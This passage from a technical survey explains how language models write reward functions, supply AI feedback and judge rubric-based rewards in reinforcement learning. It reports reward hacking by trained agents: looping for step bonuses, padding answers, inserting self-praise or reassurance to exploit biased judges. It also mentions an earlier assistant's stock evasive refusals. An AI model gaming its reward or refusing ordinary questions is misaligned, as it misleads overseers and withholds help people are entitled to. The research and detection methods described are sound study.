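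Reading is not foolproof, however. Ma and colleagues print a revision for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 decided to add "a penalty for large angular velocities" to make the motion more stable. For any speed ω above 5, the code subtracts

exp(−10 (ω − 5))

from the reward. At a speed of 5.1 the penalty is 0.37, but at 6 it is only 0.00005. The faster the object spins, the less the agent loses, which is the reverse of what GPT-4 intended. The paper does not mention the error. The metric did not reveal it either, because it counts successful turns and ignores stability. It actually rose from 9.29 to 10.43, although each figure comes from a single training run and the difference may be chance.

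The humanoid's reward contains a similar mistake. A term labelled as a penalty for having both feet off the ground reads positions 54 and 55 in the robot's list of observations. In the list that Ma and colleagues print, those positions hold the forces at two joints, and the force-sensor readings begin at position 75. The code also adds up the count over all the robots training in parallel and subtracts the total from each one's reward, so a robot that jumps gets the same penalty as the others. The next version of the reward kept this term, and the robot trained with it hopped. The person's later comments mention the missing torso penalty but not this error.

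To catch such mistakes, a reviewer has to test the function with numbers or check what each variable contains, because the names and comments describe the intended calculation, which may differ from the actual one. Eureka's automatic search doesn't require anyone to read the code between rounds, so people may not use this opportunity for oversight.

### Rewards that pay the agent to wait

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked more systematically at what goes wrong. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, write reward functions for nine grid-world tasks and four simulated robot tasks, and mostly used ten training runs per condition.

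The language model's reward functions had two recurring faults. One was that the model misunderstood the environment, for example by treating the action numbers for "turn left" and "move forward" as compass directions, or by using information that the program did not provide. The other was what Wang and colleagues call *reward flooding*, in which small bonuses at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, so the agent walked in circles to collect it and completed the task about 5% of the time. Less often, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

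The corridor from the start of the report shows why such a small bonus can do so much harm. The agent stands at the door with the key. Opening the door pays R and ends the episode. The program also pays a bonus b for every step on which the agent holds the key and the door stays shut. If the agent waits n steps before it opens the door, its return is

V(n) = b(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + γⁿR = b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿR

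Opening the door at once is worth R. The gain from waiting is therefore

V(n) − R = (1 − γⁿ) × (b/(1 − γ) − R)

The first factor is positive for any wait, so everything depends on the second. Waiting pays if

b > (1 − γ)R

and in that case a longer wait is always better.

Wang and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in the grid worlds. With R = 1, the limit on the bonus is 0.01 per step. At b = 0.02, opening the door at once is worth 1, waiting 100 steps first is worth 1.63, and never opening it is worth 2. With the γ of 0.9 used earlier for the corridor, the limit is 0.1 and the same bonus does no harm. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the function alone whether the bonus is safe, because that also depends on γ, which is set in the learning algorithm, and on whether success ends the episode.

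The agent that walked in circles fits this calculation. If it moved forward on more than half its steps, it collected more than 0.01 per step on average. Another function gave a reward of 0.01 for each step on which the agent held the key, which is exactly the limit for a final reward of 1.

The usual fix is to give the reward only once, when the agent first picks up the key. This removes the reason to wait, but a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers because, as Wang and colleagues note, the generated functions need not be potential-based.

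### Documentation, revision and luck

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model could repair its own reward functions. After a short training run, a program checked the results against simple rules. For example, it warned of possible reward hacking if the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. The model then revised the function, up to three times. The table gives success rates for five of the grid worlds.

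| Task | Task reward only | Model's first function | Model's revised function | Human-written function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, small room | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, larger room | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The generated rewards helped most where the agent rarely succeeded without them and where the task had clear stages, such as fetching a key. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent already had some success with the task's own reward, they lowered the agent's performance.

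Much of the improvement came without the specific warnings. When the model received only the success rate and average reward, its revised functions reached 68.6% in the larger DoorKey room and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. A fixed list of common faults, with no diagnosis of the particular function, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. Adding the specific warnings gave the figures in the table, but this further gain was not statistically clear.

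Wang and colleagues then gave the model the list of faults and complete documentation from the start. None of the resulting functions used an invalid action or undocumented information. Haiku's first attempts succeeded 79.2% of the time in the larger DoorKey room and 52.1% in KeyCorridor, about 21 percentage points more than before on both tasks. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, reached 91.1% and 84.2%. Revision raised Opus 5 to 99.9% on both tasks but lowered Haiku's result in KeyCorridor. None of the six changes from revision, across three models and two tasks, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Good documentation therefore seems to provide part of the improvement attributed to revision in the first experiment.

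The warnings can be wrong. Removing the reward-hacking rule raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, although each figure comes from only three runs. On two running tasks, the rule gave a false warning in every round because the tasks have no definition of success and the program recorded a success rate of zero. These warnings led the model to remove useful parts of its reward function, and it had no information that would have shown they were false.

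The results also show that success depended heavily on which function the model happened to write. In the larger DoorKey room, success rates varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points when Wang and colleagues retrained agents on one function, but 47.5 points when they used different functions from the same model. Generating three functions and keeping the one that did best in a short trial raised success from 58.3% to 92.3%. This selection step is a small version of Eureka's search and relies just as heavily on a sound measure of success.

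### Letting the model write the metric too

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, treat the human-written metric as the main limitation of Eureka. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a description of the task and the robot in ordinary language. Language models write both the reward functions and the metrics that rank the trained agents. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to or better than Eureka's, including with cheaper models. They too find that the average function fails, so the system needs several runs to find a good one.

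This saves work where a metric is hard to write, but it removes the independent check. In the door task with the wrong description, Eureka's search discards a function that closes the door because it scores zero on the human metric. A system that works from the description alone could write both a reward for closing the door and a metric that counts closed doors. The selected agent would then score highly for doing the opposite of what the benchmark's designers wanted, and they would find out only by watching the agent or reading the metric.

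## AI preferences under written principles for chat models

A reward function written as code can only use quantities that a program can measure, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a handle. Such code can't measure how harmful a chat model's answer is, but a language model can compare two answers and pick the one that better fits a principle a person has written in ordinary words. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this idea at Anthropic to train a chat model to be harmless without collecting any human judgements of harm.

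They also wanted to fix a fault in their earlier assistant, which often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions because human raters had rewarded evasion. The new model was meant to engage with such questions and explain its objections.

### Critique and revision

The first stage produces examples for the model to imitate:

1. A chat model that people's ratings have made helpful, but not harmless, receives a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
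2. The program draws one of 16 written principles at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer. The model points out that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The program asks for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against hacking.
4. The program repeats the critique and the rewrite, with a new draw each time, until it has four revisions.

Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the revisions, along with helpful answers to ordinary questions. This gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, because it can only reinforce answers that the model produces.

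The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, even though the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference. Bai and colleagues kept it because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but a critique that is often wrong and hardly affects the revision doesn't reliably explain why the answer changed.

### One comparison, from principle to reward

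In the second stage, the model from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt. A *feedback model*, usually a plain pretrained language model, then compares them using a principle that the program draws from a second set of 16. For example, answer A might explain why hacking the wifi would be wrong, while answer B recommends the app. The principle might be to choose the less harmful answer, the one more likely to come from "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person".

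The program lists the answers as options (A) and (B) and reads the probability that the feedback model gives to each option. In an invented example, these are 0.64 for A and 0.16 for B, with the remaining 0.20 on other text. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. These two values form a *soft label*, which records how strongly the feedback model prefers A, while a *hard label* would record only that it chose A.

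A reward model learns from these labels with the same pairwise loss that Motif used. As with Lin and colleagues' repeated rankings, a preference of 0.8 pushes the gap between the two scores towards 1.39. A hard label sets no such target, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

Finally, the chat model trains on the reward model's scores. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. In theory, the best policy is then

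π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y and r(y) is the answer's score. If A and B were equally likely at the start, A ends up four times as likely as B with β = 1, and about a million times as likely with β = 0.1.

Overconfident labels can therefore have a large effect. Bai and colleagues also asked the feedback model to reason step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually ended by naming one of the answers, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the trained chat model gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to 40–60% worked best. At 60%, the gap in scores is only 0.41, and with β = 0.1 answer A ends up 58 times as likely as B. Without step-by-step reasoning, soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the feedback model's stated confidence was already fairly accurate.

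### What people still supplied

The paper's abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight. That is roughly true for harmfulness, but people made all 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. The reward model trained on these and 182,831 comparisons from the feedback model. The helpful model that wrote the first answers had also trained on people's ratings, and the researchers wrote worked examples for the prompts. They chose the principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and suggest that a wider group of people should redevelop them.

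Crowdworkers also tested the result by talking to pairs of models and picking the better response at each turn. They found the new model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, and it was almost never evasive.

This result shows that developers can change a written standard without collecting new human labels, as with Motif's prompts. It does not show that the feedback model judges harm better than people do, because the older approach was trained to a different standard from the one used in the test. Its human labels dated from when workers simply picked the more harmless answer, which favoured evasion. The instructions for the new test were to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

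The model also learned to follow the principles to excess. With too much training, it became harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added reassurance to most answers. When one user asked whether white people are superior, it told the user that they were "valued and worthy". Bai and colleagues treat this as reward hacking. Rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers seemed to help, but somebody had to read the answers to notice the problem.

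Using more principles made the revised answers more varied, but did not raise their harmlessness scores. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) uses only one principle, such as "best for humanity". The feedback model first answers the question, then criticises other answers using its own as a reference. Because the principle is so general, most of the detail about what makes an answer good has to come from the model.

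### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Bai and colleagues mixed human and AI feedback, so their experiment could not compare the two cleanly. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared them on summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They trained the smallest version of PaLM 2 and used the large version as the labeller. Because language models tend to favour an answer for its position, the labeller judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the team averaged the results.

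Human raters then compared the finished models. In the table, the baseline is the model before reinforcement learning, and each figure is the share of comparisons that the first model won.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback, small labeller, against baseline | 68% | not tested |
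| Direct scoring, small labeller, against baseline | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the table is statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, raters judged each answer separately and found 88% harmless with AI feedback, 76% with human feedback and 64% for the baseline. The human labels for this task and for the *Constitutional AI* comparison came from Anthropic's earlier work, so a weakness in those labels may explain part of both results.

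Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining AI and human feedback gave no improvement over human feedback alone, although they tried only some of the possible ways to combine them.

The most surprising result came from the small labeller. On summaries, its choices matched people's only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78% for the large labeller, yet the model trained on its labels did almost as well as the one trained on the large labeller's. Averaging the labeller's preferences over both orders of the answers may be part of the reason. If a labeller gives 90% to whichever answer comes first, each answer averages 50%, and the reward model learns no false preference from that pair. Accuracy still matters, since in a separate test the model trained on more accurate labels was significantly better.

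*Direct scoring* leaves out the reward model. During training, the labeller rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is based on the average rating, weighted by the probability of each number:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the labeller gives probabilities of 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The program then rescales it to between −1 and 1. On summaries, raters preferred this method to a reward model trained on the same small labeller's choices in 60% of comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on the starting model's answers goes out of date as the answers change, whereas the labeller can score the model's current answers.

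Scoring answers separately and comparing them directly can produce different preferences. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both people and language models. The choice of format can therefore change which answer is judged better, even if the written instructions stay the same.

### Better feedback or better examples

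Developers trained many open chat models first to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then on feedback from GPT-4, a stronger model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the feedback was making up for weak examples from GPT-3.5. They call the model that writes the examples the *teacher* and the model that compares answers the *critic*.

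In the first setup, various open models imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and trained on a strong critic's preferences for the rest. With GPT-4 or Claude as the critic, most models scored more than ten percentage points higher than when they imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. But imitating the critic's answers worked as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, training on its preferences added little or nothing to imitation.

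The test should have favoured the feedback, because the same model, with the same prompt, supplied both the training preferences and the final judgements. The results therefore measure agreement with GPT-4 or Claude, whereas Lee and colleagues used human raters.

Sharma and colleagues use a simulation of 100 possible answers to illustrate one reason why imitating a teacher can work better than learning from a critic's feedback. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. The critic compares 500,000 pairs of the student's answers with no systematic mistakes. Training on these comparisons improves the student, but less than imitating the teacher does, because the student produces hardly any excellent answers for the critic to prefer. Feedback could beat imitation if the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher.

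The base model matters too. Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 7B on each other's training pairs and compared both with an older GPT-3 model. Mistral won 68.5% of its comparisons after training on Llama's pairs, against 71.1% with its own. Llama improved only slightly with Mistral's better pairs, from 45.0% to 47.6%.

Lee and colleagues' earlier results limit this objection. In their work on helpful dialogue, the model that gave direct scores was the same one that training started from, so a stronger critic cannot explain why raters preferred the trained version in 66% of comparisons. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) also questions whether the most capable models give much better feedback on every task. Feedback can help even when the critic is no stronger than the teacher, but a study that uses a stronger critic has to compare its result with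 that of imitating the critic.

Sharma and colleagues make a narrower claim than their title may suggest. They do not extend it to human feedback, because people find it easier to choose a good answer than to write one. For a language model, writing an answer can take less compute than comparing two, because it has to read both to compare them.

### A model that grades its own answers

A model that learns from its own judgements might also become a better judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University tested this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

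They first trained it on 3,200 human-written question-and-answer examples and 1,630 examples of grading. People had ranked the answers in the grading examples. A language model wrote the grades and reasons, and the researchers kept only those that matched the human ranking. Each round then has four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each.
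3. It grades each answer three times out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the program averages the grades.
4. The model trains to prefer its highest-graded answer over its lowest-graded one, using a method that needs no separate reward model.

| | After the human examples | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
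| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Top-graded answers that people also ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Average length of answer | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became better at both answering and grading. In a small blind test judged by the researchers themselves, its advantage over a model trained only on the human-written answers also grew. But most of the improvement in grading came before the loop began. Adding the grading examples raised agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training added another three points. The wording of the grading prompt mattered even more, and agreement was only 26.6% with a different five-point scale.

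The answers also more than doubled in length, although the grading prompt gives the fifth point only to answers "without extraneous information". Longer answers may well be better, but GPT-4 judged the main comparison, and language-model judges often prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether reward hacking occurs. They expect the gains to level off in practice.

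*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes self-rewarding loops mathematically. In its simplified setting, the reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the language model already gives it. The loop therefore receives no outside information and reinforces answers the model already rates as likely.

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. With this reward and β = 1, the formula for the best policy squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Over three rounds, the first answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This makes the model more reliable if that answer is correct, but confidently wrong if it isn't.

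The paper points to experiments in which this kind of reward outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks, so the first case does occur. Yuan's loop was also less closed than the simplified model, because it began with human rankings and used a different model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop each round of training.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) proposes making the model's different ways of judging agree. This can remove contradictions between them but cannot reveal an error they all share.

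### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Even a separate evaluator with carefully written principles has preferences of its own. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models built from two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They gave the reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer.

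In earlier work, members of the team found that a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The same developer trained both models on the same preference data. The new study tested ten reward models with 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom more highly, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. On average, the Gemma group's ten top-scoring words included five about relationships and none about achievement or freedom, while the Llama group's included 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement or freedom.

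The same difference appears in the original language models, before any preference training. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families on identical data. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. When they used more data, about 100,000 comparisons, the gap largely disappeared, but models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two. A pair of reward models from another team still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

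These tests mostly used one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues infer the effect on chat models from the top-scoring words. The result still matters for *Constitutional AI*, where a pretrained model compares responses and the reward model also starts as a language model. Human comparisons can move a reward model away from its inherited preferences. Comparisons from a feedback model with the same preferences may instead reinforce them, although the experiments did not test this.

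Such a bias is systematic, so asking the same model repeatedly will not remove it. Reading the principles will not reveal it, because a principle like "choose the less harmful answer" does not mention freedom or love. Comparing evaluators from different model families can expose the difference, as it did here, but people still have to decide which preference they want.

### Where AI feedback fits in current training

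A 2026 update of *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) concludes that human feedback remains the dominant method for aligning language models and presents AI feedback as a cheaper replacement or supplement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, describes work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones. Both cover the field as a whole and do not establish how much any particular company now relies on written principles.

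The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how language-model judges, first used to supply cheap comparisons between two answers, were later also used to evaluate finished models. More recently, developers have used these judges to score answers against written criteria, which extends reinforcement learning to questions whose answers no program can check.

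## Rubrics scored by a language-model judge

A program can compare a maths answer with an answer key or run tests on a piece of code, but it can't check whether medical advice is complete, safe and clear. For tasks like giving medical advice, developers have mostly used an overall judgement as the reward, either from a reward model or from a judge that rates each answer from 1 to 10. But reward models often rely on superficial features such as length, and a single rating doesn't show which qualities of the answer it was based on.

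*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate rubric, or written list of criteria, for each question. A rubric can name the exact facts that a good answer needs, whereas the principles in *Constitutional AI* apply to every prompt.

Rubrics can also help where a program can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that a right-or-wrong reward ignores the quality of the reasoning. It describes one project in which combining program checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

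### From verdicts to a reward

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' training data concerns a man of 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 units (milliequivalents) but recommends about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, including these four:

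- applies the formula for the full requirement (weight 5)
- recommends about 150 units over the first four hours (weight 5)
- explains why the first dose is only a partial correction (weight 4)
- mentions that the blood values indicate severe acidosis (weight 2)

The judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

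The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16, but four invented answers are enough to show the calculation.

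| Answer | Formula (5) | Dose (5) | Partial correction (4) | Severity (2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | met | not met | 14/16 = 0.875 | +1.34 |
| B | met | met | not met | not met | 10/16 = 0.625 | +0.45 |
| C | not met | not met | met | met | 6/16 = 0.375 | −0.45 |
| D | not met | not met | not met | met | 2/16 = 0.125 | −1.34 |

Suppose answer C recommends "a small first dose" without giving a number, and the judge wrongly accepts this as the 150 units. C's reward rises to 0.69 and its advantage to +0.39. B's advantage falls to +0.17, although the judge's verdicts on B haven't changed. Training now favours C over B, even though B gives the correct dose.

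Rubrics can also contain mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics include "pitfall" criteria for common errors, but two examples in the paper word these criteria in opposite ways. In the bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall is "Does not mention the risks" of rapid overcorrection, so an answer meets the criterion by making the error. In a chemistry rubric, the pitfall is that the answer "must not" make a certain false assumption, so a good answer meets it. Both have a weight of −1, which in a weighted sum would penalise the good chemistry answer. The researchers gave pitfalls a weight of +0.9 in their own weighted sum, which would reward the medical answer for leaving out the warning.

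A reader can spot this kind of mistake in a single rubric, but the medical dataset alone contains about 155,000 criteria, and no one is likely to read them all.

### What rubrics added to a plain rating

GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote the scientific ones, both working from reference answers. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge, and the agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

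Gunjal and colleagues tested the agent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA Diamond than training on a plain rating from 1 to 10. In this method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted sum, which worked better overall but is harder to inspect. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

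A further experiment, which trained agents on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, helps separate the rubric's effect from that of the reference answer.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

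Giving the judge a reference answer but no rubric raised the score by 7.8 points. A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much, and combining the two added 12 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a reference answer or a rubric.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain there may only reflect better agreement with this judge. The gain on GPQA Diamond is smaller but doesn't have this problem, because its questions have fixed answers.

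### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an agent trains against a judge that gives credit too easily. They trained agents on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the judge's verdicts.

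By the panel's standard, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the untrained agent's answers were wrong 17% of the time in medicine and 24% in science, and most of the errors were false acceptances. During training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, and counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

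| Judge during training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Testing a judge before training can greatly underestimate its errors during training, because the agent learns to write the kinds of answers that the judge misjudges. The medical agent's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 with the weaker judge, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the end of training.

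The judge's errors fell into three groups of similar size. It accepted answers that met only part of a multi-part criterion, credited points that answers implied but never stated, and accepted related ideas in place of the required ones. The stronger judge made only about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

A panel of three large models is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no other judge. The agent writes answers with the rubric in view, and the program compares how likely the agent is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the agent learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weaker judge, they stopped converging at around the time the panel's score peaked, while the judge's own score kept rising. But this signal can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because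 it only measures how well the agent has learned the rubric.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained agent's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained agent's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained agent's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

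Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6% was for being correct or for leaving something out. An agent can get most of the reward by writing more, and the trained agents' answers became longer and contained more false claims.

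These changes occurred together, but the evidence does not show that the balance of the rubric caused them. The panel consisted entirely of language models, and the researchers trained only one agent for each setting. HealthBench is not a fully independent check on these results or on Gunjal and colleagues' main result, because 76% of the weight in its criteria is also for including something.

### Biases planted in the judge

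In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of an answer, and a judge may have many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment called CHERRL, in which they planted one known bias at a time. They describe the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

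The noise term is random error and the bias term is systematic error. Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when the bias term grows during training while true quality stays level or falls.

True quality can't be measured directly, so an ordinary rubric judge's score stood in for it. A second judge checked only for a planted feature, and answers that had it got a bonus of 0.5. The features were particular words, a tone of blessing or reassurance, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. The researchers tested each one on an instruction-following task and on medical questions, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent.

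The average gap between the biased score and the ordinary one is 0.5 times the share of answers with the feature, so it can't exceed 0.5. If one answer in five has the feature, the gap is 0.1. Wang and colleagues placed the start of hacking roughly where the gap reached 0.1 and the feature was also common among the highest-scoring answers. After that point, the biased score kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell.

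The table shows the six runs, out of eight, in which hacking appeared. It did not appear with the tone bias on instruction following or the format bias on medical questions, possibly because the agent rarely wrote answers that fit these biases. The final score is on IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. Agents trained without a planted bias scored 33.3 on IFBench and 47.4 on HealthBench.

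| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio early in training | Start of hacking (step) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medicine, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

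The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in good and poor answers. If 5% of good answers and 9% of poor ones praise themselves, the ratio is (0.05/0.95) / (0.09/0.91), or 0.53. Within each task, hacking started earlier when the ratio was higher. One likely reason is that training makes good answers more common, along with the features that tend to appear in them, so the agent has more chances to learn that such a feature earns a bonus. There were only six runs, but the order was the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

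Self-praise took longest to appear on both tasks and did the most damage, leaving both agents with lower scores than before training. A short trial could therefore miss this bias.

Once hacking started, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the fixed format, which the agent produced only 66% of the time when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

### Finding reward hacking in a training log

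Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language-model agent could use the training log to find when hacking began. The agent could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers, looked for a feature that had become more common, used small programs to measure it, and then narrowed down when the change began.

The best version detected hacking in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps in five of them. It was 82 steps late on the format bias. That change was so gradual that the researchers' estimates of its start ranged from step 301 to step 443. General coding agents based on Claude and Qwen also detected hacking in every run but dated its start less accurately. A simpler monitor that judged each sampled step separately missed three of the six cases, probably because self-praise or a stock phrase looks harmless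 in one answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in many.

All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking. Each run also had only one planted bias, and the detector read the log after training finished. Finding several weak biases during training would be harder.

### Several judges, and dropping disputed answers

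If each judge has its own biases, combining several might cancel some of them out. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) first measured how much the choice of judge matters by training the same small Qwen model on the same medical rubrics with each of five judges. Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 25.7% to between 29.6% and 33.9%, depending on the judge.

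Liu and colleagues found that simply averaging two judges' ratings was worse than using the better judge alone. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave a score of 33.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone gave 29.6%, and their average gave 30.7%.

The first is to give more weight to a confident judge. Each judge rates the answer from 1 to 5, and the program reads the probability that the judge assigns to every rating. From these it calculates an average rating and a variance, and the judge's weight is

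weight = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge gives a 4 with probability 1, so its weight is 1. The other gives a 2 or a 4 with equal probability, so its average is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 = 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

The other change is to drop disputed answers. On the medical questions, if the two judges' scores for an answer differ by more than 1.2 points, the program replaces that answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely.

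| Reward from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9% |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| Both, plain average, disputed answers dropped | 29.5% |
| Both, weighted by confidence, disputed answers dropped | 36.4% |

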